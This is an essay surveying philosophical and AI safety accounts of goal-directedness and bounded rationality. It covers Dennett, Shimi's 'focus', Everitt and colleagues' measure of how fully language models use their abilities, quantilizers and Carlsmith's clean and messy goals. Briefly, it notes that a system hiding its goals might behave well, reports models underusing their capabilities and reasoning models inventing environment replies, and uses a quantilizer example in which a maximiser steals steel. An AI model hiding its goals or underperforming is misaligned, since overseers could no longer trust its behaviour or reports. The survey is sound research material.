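In an ordinary sense, the weak player did have a false belief. She may truthfully say afterwards that she thought the exchange was best. But this belief was the result of her calculation, so it can't explain why the calculation went wrong. In a fast game, she may move without forming any such belief. An observer who explained every bad move by a false belief would also need a new one for each position, and the list would be about as informative as the lookup table in Shah's game of noughts and crosses. The explanation that she looks only two moves ahead is much shorter, and it also applies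 to positions she hasn't played yet.

The remedies are different too. The man at the café lacked a fact, which he learned from the notice on the door. The chess player might find the mate if she had another twenty minutes, without learning anything new about the rules or the board.

If efficiency is judged relative to beliefs, the man therefore counts as efficient but the chess player does not, because her move was poor even given what she believed. If a system counts as more goal-directed the more efficiently it acts on its beliefs, then she was less directed at winning than her opponent, even though she may just be worse at chess.

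### Building up from what the agent can work out

Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects to Dennett on similar grounds, using examples from logic and mathematics instead of chess. If an observer assumes perfect rationality, any student who knows the rules of a first-year logic course and wants to answer correctly should get full marks, and a mathematician who knows the axioms of a theory should already believe all its theorems. Since few students get full marks and new theorems surprise people, Jago concludes that the method attributes far too many beliefs. It can't distinguish what an agent believes from what the agent might come to believe after more thought.

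Jago asks how an observer can revise downwards from perfect rationality, as Dennett suggests, and finds no good method. One candidate comes from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who measured an agent's competence by how many nested words such as "every" and "some" it can handle. "Everyone has a friend whom every teacher likes" has three. But on this measure, all sentences without such words are equally easy, however long they are, so the agent still believes every logical truth of that kind. The measure also gives the agent the same competence on every subject, even though a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem may reason much less well about anything else.

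Jago instead proposes that the observer start with the statements the agent agrees to and the everyday facts it has directly experienced, then add the conclusions the agent could reach from these in a limited number of steps. The limit is the smallest number of steps needed to explain what the agent does. For instance, a woman who sees black clouds, knows that they mean rain, and wants to stay dry needs only a step or two to decide to take an umbrella. The observer can explain why she took it without crediting her with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

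In the chess case, the observer would start with the rules and the position and add what the player can work out by looking, say, three half-moves ahead. This explains why she missed the mate, and it also predicts that she will fall into traps that take more than three half-moves to close. But the observer has to use the same limit for the player's other games, because a limit that changes with every move to fit what she did predicts nothing.

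Jago accepts one odd consequence of the proposal. An observer may have to say that someone believes it is Friday and believes that if it is Friday the shop is shut, but doesn't believe that the shop is shut. Jago compares this to a row of colour patches running from red to orange. Neighbouring patches differ so little that any sharp boundary looks artificial, but the two ends are clearly different colours. Similarly, missing a single inference seems strange, but missing a long chain of them is what separates a beginner from an expert.

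### Doing without the assumption

A chapter in Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's *Content and Consciousness Revisited*, a collection of essays on Dennett's first book, goes further and denies that he needs a rationality assumption at all. It accepts that something must narrow down the beliefs and desires that fit a given piece of behaviour. But scientists in every field have more theories than their data can decide between, and they choose the ones that are simple and predict well. Psychologists can do the same without a special rule in favour of rationality.

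The chapter gives the example of a linguist translating an unknown language. A speaker agrees to "p ka q" when he agrees to p and rejects q. The linguist could translate "ka" as "or", or could translate it as "and" and suppose that the speaker is irrational. "Or" is the better translation because, if the speaker is rational and means "or", the linguist can predict how he will respond to thousands of other sentences, whereas the linguist can predict almost nothing if he means "and" and is irrational in some unspecified way. But if the speaker's mistakes had a pattern, such as always involving one especially difficult sentence, the theory that he is irrational might predict better, in which case the linguist should prefer it.

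On this view, people may well turn out to be mostly rational, but that would be a discovery. Similarly, physicists discovered that electrons have negative charge without needing a rule that every theory must include something negatively charged.

This seems right about prediction, but it is less decisive against the argument from identity, according to which a state wouldn't be an intention to leave the room if it had no tendency to make its owner leave. The chapter's answer is that scientists often revise everyday words, and that arguing over whether an irrational intention is still an intention is like arguing over whether a wrap is a sandwich. That may be fair for a state that occasionally fails to have its usual effects. But if a state never had any of them, the word "intention" would mean something else in the new theory.

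Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, accept that anyone who has beliefs ought to hold them rationally, but reject the claim that anyone who has beliefs must in fact be rational to some extent. Dennett's example of chess players who make illegal moves supports only the first claim. Rejecting the second conflicts with Cherniak's requirement of minimal rationality as well as Dennett's assumption of ideal rationality.

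Formal definitions of goal-directedness could use a weaker rationality assumption. Orseau and colleagues, for instance, could include agents that look only a few moves ahead, and the weak chess player's behaviour would then fit the goal of winning very well. The drawback is that more behaviour fits some goal when the definition allows more kinds of limits on the agent, so it would have to penalise complicated limits as it already penalises complicated goals.

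### Robots with beliefs but no rationality

Datteri separates attributing mental states from attributing rationality, and argues that an observer can do either without the other. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on before it turns towards the kitchen. An observer who takes the intentional stance supposes that the robot wants to recharge, believes that its docking station is in the kitchen, and will do whatever is most rational. Another observer might attribute the same belief and desire but predict the turn from a simple regularity, that when the robot wants to recharge, it goes to the room where it believes the station is. Such regularities needn't be rational. The observer might hold that whenever the robot believes b, and believes that a implies b, it comes to believe a. This is a fallacy, but an observer who knows that the robot reasons this way can still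 predict it.

An observer can also treat a system as rational without attributing beliefs to it. Datteri cites the psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis, in which the analyst specifies a system's goal, its environment and assumptions about its computing limits, then works out the best behaviour under those conditions. For human memory, the goal might be to find information when a person needs it. Anderson doesn't claim that memory wants to do this or performs the calculation.

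The two attributions seem separable in particular cases, but it is doubtful that they could be separated completely. Datteri considers an observer who assumes that a robot always does the least rational thing, given its beliefs and desires. A robot that always took the worst available action for recharging would behave exactly like one that was rationally trying to run its battery down, so the observer would need some other reason to say that it wanted to recharge.

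Datteri mainly criticises experiments on whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. In the most developed questionnaire, participants look at 34 short picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot, and choose between descriptions that refer to mental states and descriptions that don't. In other studies, participants judge whether a face looks as if it has a mind. Datteri objects that none of these studies measures what people expect the robot to do. A pedestrian may think that a driverless car wants to avoid hitting her and still not trust it to stop at the crossing. He points out that the 1995 jumping-circle experiment did test for expectations of rational behaviour, and that researchers who study robots could borrow such methods.

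## The case for separating having a goal from performing well

Cherniak lowers the standard of rationality that an agent has to meet, but on his account an agent that falls below it still has no beliefs or desires. Some AI safety researchers think performance is the wrong thing to look at, because an agent can be wholly devoted to a goal even if it is very bad at reaching it.

Adam Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, gives the example of AlphaGo, which would lose consistently to AlphaZero, a stronger Go program. AlphaGo is the same program whoever it plays, so it can hardly have the goal of winning against people but not against AlphaZero. A comment under the blog post *Goal-directedness* makes the same point with a zebra that swims across a river as fast as it can. The zebra is trying to get across even if a crocodile catches it.

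These two cases concern whether an agent achieves its goal, and both are compatible with definitions based on efficiency. The maximum entropy measure gives the maximum score to a mouse that gets the cheese one time in a hundred. A harder case is a beginner at Go who loses because her moves are poor, since under those definitions each poor move makes her count as less goal-directed. Shimi thinks she is as directed at winning as a strong player, although he admits that if she plays badly enough, it becomes debatable whether she is trying to win.

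### Focus

Shimi's alternative measure, which he calls focus, uses reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. To find an agent's focus on a goal:

1. Assign a reward of 1 to every state in which the goal is achieved and 0 to every other state.
2. Train policies on this reward and keep all of them, including the half-trained ones.
3. Measure how far the agent's policy is from these, for example by counting the states in which it acts differently from the nearest one.
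4. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

A beginner who plays exactly like a half-trained Go program therefore has maximal focus on winning, and so does a champion who plays like a fully trained one.

It is hard to decide how much training is enough. If none is required, every policy qualifies, including one that resigns on the first move, because training could have started from it. Shimi suggested requiring that the learning algorithm has updated its estimate for every state at least once. Joe Collman replied that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable. But if the algorithm generalises, one game can change its estimates for a vast number of positions, which makes the requirement too easy to meet. Shimi gave up the requirement and had no replacement for it.

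So focus keeps a standard of efficiency but makes it relative. Training on a goal makes policies better at reaching it, so any minimum amount of training sets a minimum level of performance. Above that level, playing better does not increase focus, and mistakes do not reduce it as long as they are the mistakes a learner would make. A beginner who made odd mistakes of her own would still count as less focused. This is close to Stich's account of belief, with a learning algorithm in place of the observer.

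Michele Campolo found a different problem. In Campolo's example, an agent moves along a row of 1,000 squares, and on each square it can either step to the next one or go back to the start. One agent has learned to visit square 500 as often as possible, and another has learned to do the same for square 501. Their policies differ only on square 500, where the first agent goes back to the start and the second steps forward. The first agent therefore has almost maximal focus on reaching square 501, but it never gets there.

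Shimi responded that perhaps we can't distinguish these two goals by behaviour. That seems wrong here, since anyone who watched a single trip would see the difference. The distance counts all disagreements equally, even though this one determines the outcome. Giving more weight to disagreements that matter more for reaching the goal would fix this, but it would also make the distance depend on performance again.

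Shimi's later version, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, reintroduces efficiency. It replaces the single number with four measures: how complex the goal is, how widely the system reaches it across environments, how well the goal explains the behaviour, and how efficient the system is.

### Inferring goals from plans that fail

If a beginner's mistakes shouldn't count against her having a goal, an observer needs a way to recognise the goal despite them. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that does this by treating the agent as a planner that stops planning too soon.

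In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, when it should first have collected two more keys from the bottom of the maze. It can then no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumed that the agent was planning perfectly would wrongly rule out the blue gem as its goal, because no sensible route to that gem starts this way. Some earlier methods also assumed that an agent's goal is always achievable, so they don't work once the agent has made its goal unreachable.

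The model agent of Tan and colleagues works in a loop:

1. It draws a search budget at random, which is the number of positions it will examine before it stops. Medium budgets are the most likely.
2. It searches for a plan until it reaches the goal or the budget runs out, then settles for a partial plan that leads somewhere promising.
3. It follows that plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then searches again.

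The search is also noisy. The agent examines a position with probability proportional to e^(−f/γ), where f is the cost of getting there plus the agent's guess at the remaining cost, and γ is the amount of noise. If two positions have f = 10 and f = 12, an agent with γ = 1 examines the one with the lower f first 88 per cent of the time. With γ = 4, the figure drops to 62 per cent.

The observer keeps a large set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the agent moves, the observer drops hypotheses that predicted different moves and extends the remaining plans when they run out. In the maze, the observer identified the blue gem as the agent's goal although the agent never reached it. In tests on a range of planning problems, it did better than a standard method that treats mistakes as random slips, often with far less computation.

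Tan pointed out in a comment to Shimi that this model separates two ways of being limited. An agent can lack competence, meaning it judges poorly which positions are promising, or it can lack effort, meaning it judges well but doesn't search for long. Neither limitation changes the agent's goal.

This improves on assuming perfect planning, but the observer still makes a rationality assumption, namely that the agent tries to plan efficiently but runs out of resources. If the agent had a quirk the model doesn't allow for, such as a fear of blue doors, the observer could easily infer the wrong gem. The observer also chooses from a list of possible goals, which makes the task much easier than it would be with a complete stranger.

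### How much of its ability a system uses

Consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability and not the absence of a goal, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn about behavioural measures in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring the ability first. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

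GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

Here R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the agent would get if it made full use of its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

Suppose the task is to stack the two tallest of several blocks, and two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. A model that could build 17.5 cm but builds 17 cm gains 2 cm over that average out of a possible 2.5 cm, so it scores 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. A less capable model that also builds 17 cm, the most it can, scores 1. On this measure, a weak chess player who plays as well as she can is fully directed at winning.

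Everitt and colleagues used this task and three others in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, that is 1 cm for a single reading and 0.5 cm for the average of four. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured that carefully every time, which gave them R*. They then gave the model the whole task.

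In the second task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which takes thought but no measuring. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with text from Wikipedia. The fourth task added measuring to all of this. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task.

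Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built an inferior pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was too small to be certain.

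In the third task, the models' scores did not match their performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built towers about as well as when building was their only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built nearly perfectly in isolation but no better than the rest in the full task, so their scores were lower. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the first task, though not to the level it was capable of.

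Conversation length does not fully explain why the models did worse on the full task. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves.

If a model carelessly takes only one reading per block in both the ability test and the full task, the measure underestimates its ability and gives it a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues say they have to assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. They also test only the goal in the prompt, so a model that stops measuring early may be efficiently pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short, that its developer trained it to have. The eight models are now old, and the experiment left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

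Even so, this seems the best behavioural answer to Shimi's example of the beginner. It still judges agents by their efficiency, but compares each agent's performance with what that agent could have done.

### A represented goal

A structural definition doesn't need any such comparison. In a 2021 discussion of goal-directedness, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave what he called the obvious definition. On this definition, a typical goal-directed system contains an explicit representation of a way the world could be in the future, considers a range of plans, compares how effective they seem at bringing that future about, and follows one of them. Anything else is goal-directed if it is relevantly similar to this.

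Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had proposed six criteria in 2020, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Self-awareness:* it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning:* it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism:* it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
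- *Scale:* it takes account of effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
- *Coherence:* all of it works towards the plan it judges best.
- *Flexibility:* it changes its plans when circumstances change.

None of the six criteria requires success. The beginner at Go can consider long plans and compare their outcomes while being wrong about nearly all of those outcomes. A system could also meet the criteria when it has no chance to succeed, like Rajcic and Søgaard's mouse that searches hard for cheese in a maze that has none. A thermostat fails most of the criteria, though, and many animals might too. The self-awareness criterion is particularly strict, and few other definitions of a goal include it.

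One participant in the 2021 discussion gave three reasons why AI safety research needs to look at how goals arise inside a system. Researchers want to know, before there is any behaviour to observe, whether future systems will have goals. A system hiding its goals might behave well. And if a system had a dangerous goal, its developers would need to know which part of training produced it.

Shimi replied that Kokotajlo's definition looked very much like Dennett's, since both compare a system with an ideal agent. Kokotajlo agreed they were close, but said Dennett is committed to one kind of similarity. For Dennett, a system resembles the ideal agent if an observer can predict it by treating it as one, whatever its internal workings. Kokotajlo's definition allows that those workings may matter too. Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs show the difference. As long as the rules stay the same,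 the lookup table is as predictable as the program that searches for the best move, but only the search program compares plans.

### Best by the agent's own lights

A behaviourist can reply that the structural definition tacitly assumes rationality, because a planner that follows whichever plan seems best to it is, by construction, efficient relative to its beliefs.

Whether the reply works depends on what "given how matters seem" includes. Take the weak chess player who missed a forced checkmate. Suppose she considers three moves and estimates her chance of winning with each:

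| Move | Her estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange queens | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Advance a pawn | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Give up the rook | 0.1 | 1.0 |

She exchanges queens, which is the right choice by her own estimates. But the exchange is inefficient relative to everything she believes, since the rules and the position imply that giving up the rook wins.

The reply is therefore right about the last step, in which the agent picks the plan it rates highest, but it doesn't apply to the earlier steps, in which the agent thinks of plans and rates them. A player can do both very badly and still have the goal of winning. This supports most of the structural view, which was meant to allow for poor performance, not for agents that choose plans they rate lower.

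It would be difficult to also separate having a goal from choosing actions that seem likely to achieve it. Imagine a player who rates every move by its chance of winning and then always plays the lowest-rated one. She represents winning and compares plans by how well they seem to lead to it, but anyone would say she was trying to lose.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer is a milder case. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability before ratings are considered, such as the probability that a human manager would propose it. The quantilizer then draws a plan at random from the best-rated fraction q of this distribution.

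Suppose the manager of a paperclip factory is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans. The first makes 1,000 paperclips, the second 2,000, and so on up to a million. The most productive plan involves stealing steel from the factory next door, but the utility function counts only paperclips.

| System | Average output | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Manager choosing at random | 500,500 | 0.1% |
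| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 950,500 | 1% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 995,500 | 10% |
| Maximiser | 1,000,000 | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the system produces about 5 per cent less output than a maximiser and is 100 times less likely to steal. Keeping only the top fraction q of plans can make a plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This limit is reassuring only if the manager would very rarely have proposed the theft. Even in this example, a quantilizer that made 100 such choices would have a 63 per cent chance of stealing at least once.

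The gap in goal-directedness between the quantilizer and the maximiser depends on the measure. On Everitt and colleagues' formula, with the maximiser's output as R*, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 scores (950,500 − 500,500) / (1,000,000 − 500,500), or about 0.90. The score is high because the formula is based on paperclip output, and the quantilizer makes only slightly fewer paperclips than the maximiser. On the maximum entropy measure, the quantilizer scores at most a third as much as the maximiser (ln 10 out of ln 1,000), because an observer who knows the goal still has to guess among about a hundred plans.

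The quantilizer seems to have its goal as fully as the maximiser does under Kokotajlo's definition, because it represents the same outcome and compares the same plans. It is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that having a goal more fully always means pursuing it more efficiently.

But a quantilizer only weakens the link between having a goal and performing well. As q rises towards 1, the ratings have less and less influence, and at q = 1 the system is just the manager choosing at random. Nobody would say it was pursuing paperclips just because it had calculated ratings and ignored them. Someone could also reply that a quantilizer is less goal-directed, and that this is why it is safer. That is a reasonable use of "goal-directed" if the term describes how hard the system pushes towards the outcome, rather than whether the outcome guides it at all.

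### Goals without scores

Quantilizers, focus and the maximum entropy measure all require a number for how good each outcome is. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) doubts that goals usually include such numbers. He proposes that a goal is more like a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He describes these goal-models as "local but deep", and utility functions as "global but shallow" because they can score any possible world but tend to depend on simple features, such as how much people consume.

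His example is someone who wants to build a great cathedral. The builder has a detailed sense of how the parts should fit together but may have no idea whether a 30 per cent chance of one imperfect cathedral is better than a 40 per cent chance of another. The builder keeps doing whatever seems to bring the work closer to the ideal. Similarly, a rocket locked on to a target corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on either side.

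Ngo thinks this works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A student who wants to run a major company, for example, is too far from that goal to steer towards it and has to choose between plans first. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate" because he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is.

If he is right, part of the efficiency standard survives, because an observer can still ask whether the builder's latest change brought the cathedral nearer to the ideal. But there may be no answer to how much was lost through a mistake, in which case formulas that add up such losses could not be applied.

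A comment on Ngo's post describes a system that has no utility function and doesn't compare plans. A decision transformer learns to predict what happens in recorded games. To make it play, someone specifies that the player eventually wins and has it predict the player's next move. It plays fairly well, but it doesn't reliably pick the move most likely to lead to a win. If winners often make a flourish that doesn't improve their chances, the system would make it too. It doesn't meet Kokotajlo's definition, though the specified win plainly guides what it does.

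### Clean and messy goals

To say that an agent has a goal but is bad at reaching it, we have to be able to distinguish the goal from the ability to reach it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a system in which this is easy. It has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. The engine consists of a world-model, means-end reasoning and other skills. Training could change the goal without changing the engine. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness.

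Messy goal-directedness comes from a mix of habits, impulses, rules of thumb and desires that operate in particular situations. Someone walking past a jar of biscuits may reach into it before noticing, without having wanted a biscuit a moment earlier. A bond trader with the right instincts may beat a colleague who reasons through every trade, but do badly in a market where those instincts are wrong. Carlsmith thinks that people fall somewhere between the two types, and that AI systems with roughly human abilities may too, though he says the distinction isn't fully clear to him. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on building agents out of separate parts, also allows that the parts may form an "intertwined mess" in an actual agent, although other possible agents keep them separate.

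Carlsmith gives the example of two equally strong and intelligent men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages so that he can donate them to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but loves doing this sort of work efficiently. Fred will probably be better at it, because Bob will push the animals into their cages too gently and keep getting distracted by horror.

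Bob is trying as hard as he can, so on the structural view he has the goal of doing the job well and falls short of it. His compassion makes him fall short, but it is also why he wants the money. An observer could count the compassion as a limit on his ability, like the chess player's short search, or as a second goal, which he pursues rather well whenever he is gentle with an animal. Carlsmith's description of Bob doesn't settle which of these is right.

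## Whether behaviour can tell a mistaken belief from a different goal

In *Goal-directedness*, Morgan Rogers argues against his own earlier proposal that behaviour is goal-directed if a goal explains it better than anything else does. He uses the example of a wasp that flies into a jar of sugar water set as a trap and drowns. The goal of getting sugar explains the wasp's flight fairly well. But a wasp that wanted sugar and understood traps would have gone to a flower and lived to collect more, so the goal of being in the trap predicts the flight better.

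Nobody thinks that wasps want to drown, but we can't rule it out from their flight alone. We rule it out because we know that wasps evolved to bring food back to a nest, and drowning doesn't help with that.

Behaviour can even suggest the opposite of an agent's actual goal. Suppose an agent prefers chocolate to liquorice and has to choose between two tins, but someone has swapped the labels. It picks the tin marked "chocolate" with 90 per cent probability, so it gets chocolate only 10 per cent of the time. On the signed version of the maximum entropy measure, it scores −0.37 for the goal of getting chocolate and 0.37 for getting liquorice. An agent that preferred liquorice and knew about the swap would behave the same way and get the same scores.

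Rogers has a similar worry about a chess player who loses more often than she wins, since "she is trying to lose" might explain her results better than "she is trying to win". This case is easier than the choice between two tins because the observer can look at her moves as well as her results. Someone who wanted to lose could give away her queen in the first few moves, which a weak player who wants to win doesn't do.

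### Goals with constraints

Rogers's remedy is to explain behaviour by a goal together with constraints on the agent. The observer starts with a perfectly rational agent that has the goal and sees the world as the observer does, then adds limits of three kinds:

- *Reasoning.* A chess program may be able to examine only a certain number of positions per move, and may judge them crudely, by counting pieces.
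- *Knowledge.* In liar's dice, players hide their dice from each other, so nobody knows the full state of the game. An agent may also have poor sensors, or too little time to look at everything.
- *Beliefs.* The agent may be wrong about how the world works. Rogers imagines a chess program, Shallow Green, that treats its two knights as different pieces. It has memorised how to win a certain endgame with one of them. If it reaches the same position with the other knight, it doesn't recognise the position and may lose.

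The wasp's constraint is a false belief, because the wasp overrates its chance of escaping the trap. Suppose a load of syrup is worth 10 to it, a load of nectar from a flower is worth 4, and never getting home is worth −100. If the wasp knew it had only a 5 per cent chance of escaping, the trap would have an expected utility of 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, and it would go to the flower. If it puts the chance at 98 per cent, the trap has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, so it prefers the trap. On this explanation, the wasp wants sugar and is efficient relative to its beliefs, like the man who walked to the closed café.

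If observers could add constraints without penalty, they could explain away any behaviour, so Rogers penalises explanations for their complexity. The penalty covers the complexity of the goal, of the changes that turn the observer's model of the world into the agent's, and of any limits on the agent's knowledge and reasoning. It excludes the observer's own model, because every explanation uses it, and perfect rationality, because that is the default. "It wants sugar and overrates its chance of escape" therefore gets a slightly larger penalty than "it wants sugar", but it predicts the wasp's behaviour much better.

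Constraints can also explain why an animal ignores good food. In Rogers's example, a poisonous berry is worth −100 to the animal and a sweet one is worth 2. The observer can tell them apart, but the animal can't. If a fraction p of the berries are poisonous, eating one has an expected value of

−100p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 102p,

which is negative when p is more than 1/51. So if there is more than one poisonous berry for every fifty sweet ones, the animal should avoid both kinds. Where one berry in 20 is poisonous, the average berry is worth −3.1 and the animal should leave them all. Where one in 100 is poisonous, the average is 0.98 and it should eat them all. An observer who assumed that the animal could see the difference would conclude that it hates sweet berries in one place and doesn't mind poison in the other, although its goal is the same in both.

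The drawback is that a description of an agent's constraint, such as a rule of thumb it follows, may predict everything the agent does, and the goal then no longer matters to the explanation. Rogers conjectures that any one of four components could account for any behaviour if the observer made it complicated enough and kept the other three as simple as possible. The four are the agent's picture of the world, its goal, the limits on its knowledge and the limits on its reasoning. Shah's trick proves this for goals, and Rogers thinks that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, more or less proved it for reasoning. It is unproved for the other two. Rogers expects the four explanations to be about equally complex, in which case penalising complexity would not help the observer choose between them.

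Shallow Green's play has two similar explanations. Someone who watches many of its games might conclude that it has the ordinary goal of winning at chess but plays badly because it mistakenly believes its knights are different. Or they might conclude that it is an expert at a slightly different game in which the knights really are different, which would require only a strange goal.

### Probability times utility

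In expected utility theory, an observer can trade beliefs against goals without losing any accuracy at all. Suppose a farmer can buy tickets that pay out next year, with one amount if there is a drought and another if there isn't. She thinks that a drought has a probability of 0.2. A pound would be worth 5 units of utility to her in a drought, when she would have no crop to sell, and 1 unit in a normal year. For her, a ticket that pays x pounds in a drought and y pounds in a normal year has an expected utility of

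0.2 × 5x + 0.8 × 1y = x + 0.8y.

Her neighbour thinks that a drought is as likely as not. A pound would be worth 2 units to him in a drought and 1.6 in a normal year, so for him the same ticket has an expected utility of

0.5 × 2x + 0.5 × 1.6y = x + 0.8y.

They will therefore make the same choice between any two tickets. For instance, both would rather have £10 in a drought than £12 in a normal year, but both would choose £13 in a normal year over £10 in a drought. If droughts come one year in five, she is well informed and would suffer badly in one, while he is wrong about the weather. An observer could not tell which is which from their choices, however many tickets they were offered.

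An agent's choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state of the world. An observer can replace the agent's probabilities with any other nonzero ones and rescale the utilities in each state to compensate. The man who walked to the closed café was 95 per cent sure that it was open. He would have done the same if he had been only 50 per cent sure, provided that coffee and walking both mattered to him 19 times as much on days when the café was open as on days when it was closed. This is implausible, but his walk doesn't rule it out. Similarly, an agent that ignores what would happen to it in some state may think that state impossible or may not care what happens there.

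The statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices. He had to assume that a prize's utility doesn't depend on the state in which the agent receives it, so that a pound is worth the same in a drought as in any other year. Only one set of probabilities then fits the farmers' choices. The products are 1 and 0.8, so the probabilities must be 1/1.8 and 0.8/1.8, or about 0.56 and 0.44, which is wrong for both farmers.

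An observer could check some of Savage's axioms against behaviour. For example, an agent who prefers one prize to another should do so in every state. But the farmers pass this test, because both prefer more money to less whether or not there is a drought. Their choices look exactly like those of someone for whom a pound always has the same value.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990) objected, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, that choices don't reveal which prizes have the same value in every state of the world. Suppose that a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 150 yen in another, and that an agent would be equally happy to get a dollar only in the first state or only in the second. If dollars have the same value in both states, the agent must think the states equally likely. But the agent would also be equally happy to get 100 yen only in the first state or 150 yen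 only in the second, so if yen have the same value in both states, the agent's probabilities must be 0.6 and 0.4. Each analysis assumes, as Savage requires, that some prizes have a constant value, and each fits all the agent's choices.

A defender of Savage could describe the prizes more fully, so that a pound for a farmer with no crop and a pound for a farmer with a full barn count as different prizes. It is then reasonable to assume that each prize has the same value in every state. But Savage's method also requires the agent to compare receiving the same prize in different states, and nobody can offer the farmer a pound and no crop in a year when the crop is good.

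*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler and colleagues, 1983) derives both probabilities and state-dependent utilities by also considering what the agent would prefer if the states had some hypothetical probabilities. It requires these preferences to be consistent with the agent's actual preferences. Suppose an interviewer asks the farmers to imagine that a drought has a probability of 0.5. A pound in a drought would then be worth five times as much to her as a pound in a normal year, and only 1.25 times as much to him. Their answers distinguish the two farmers, but the interviewer has to trust them to set their real beliefs aside when they answer.

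### Planners and rewards

The two farmers are perfectly rational, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is. They split the agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

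To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they then assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what the agent would do in every situation. The observer would therefore learn nothing more by watching the agent for longer.

Even so, every reward function remains possible, because for any policy one can choose a planner that produces it whatever reward function the planner is given. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial.

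Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew about two less serious ambiguities. One is the choice of scale for the utilities, which is harmless. The other arises when two goals produce the same behaviour in a particular environment, as coffee and the bus did when the café and the bus stop were side by side. If the agent is known to be perfectly rational and well informed, an observer can resolve this second ambiguity by watching it in enough other environments. The ambiguity from unknown irrationality may remain however many environments the observer sees.

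This matters for building machines that help people get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly such a machine could do by its regret, which is how far its results fall short of the best it could have achieved. They apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret for some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

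### Why simplicity doesn't choose the sensible split

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring short explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward function, even though such a planner seems an absurd explanation of anyone's behaviour. The same preference was enough to deal with Shah's twitching robot. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's alternative splits to the wasp.

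| Planner | Reward function | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks reward but misjudges traps | Sugar for the nest | It wants sugar and makes a mistake |
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the wasp does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the wasp does, 0 for anything else | It hates everything it does |
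| The reverse of the planner in the first row | Minus the sugar for the nest | It wants the nest to starve and keeps failing |

All five rows predict exactly the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the three in the middle degenerate, and prove that each is nearly as short as the shortest compatible pair. They measure length by Kolmogorov complexity. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take the shortest planner and reward function that together produce the policy, and suppose that they take up n bits.
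2. A short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", turns this pair into the policy.
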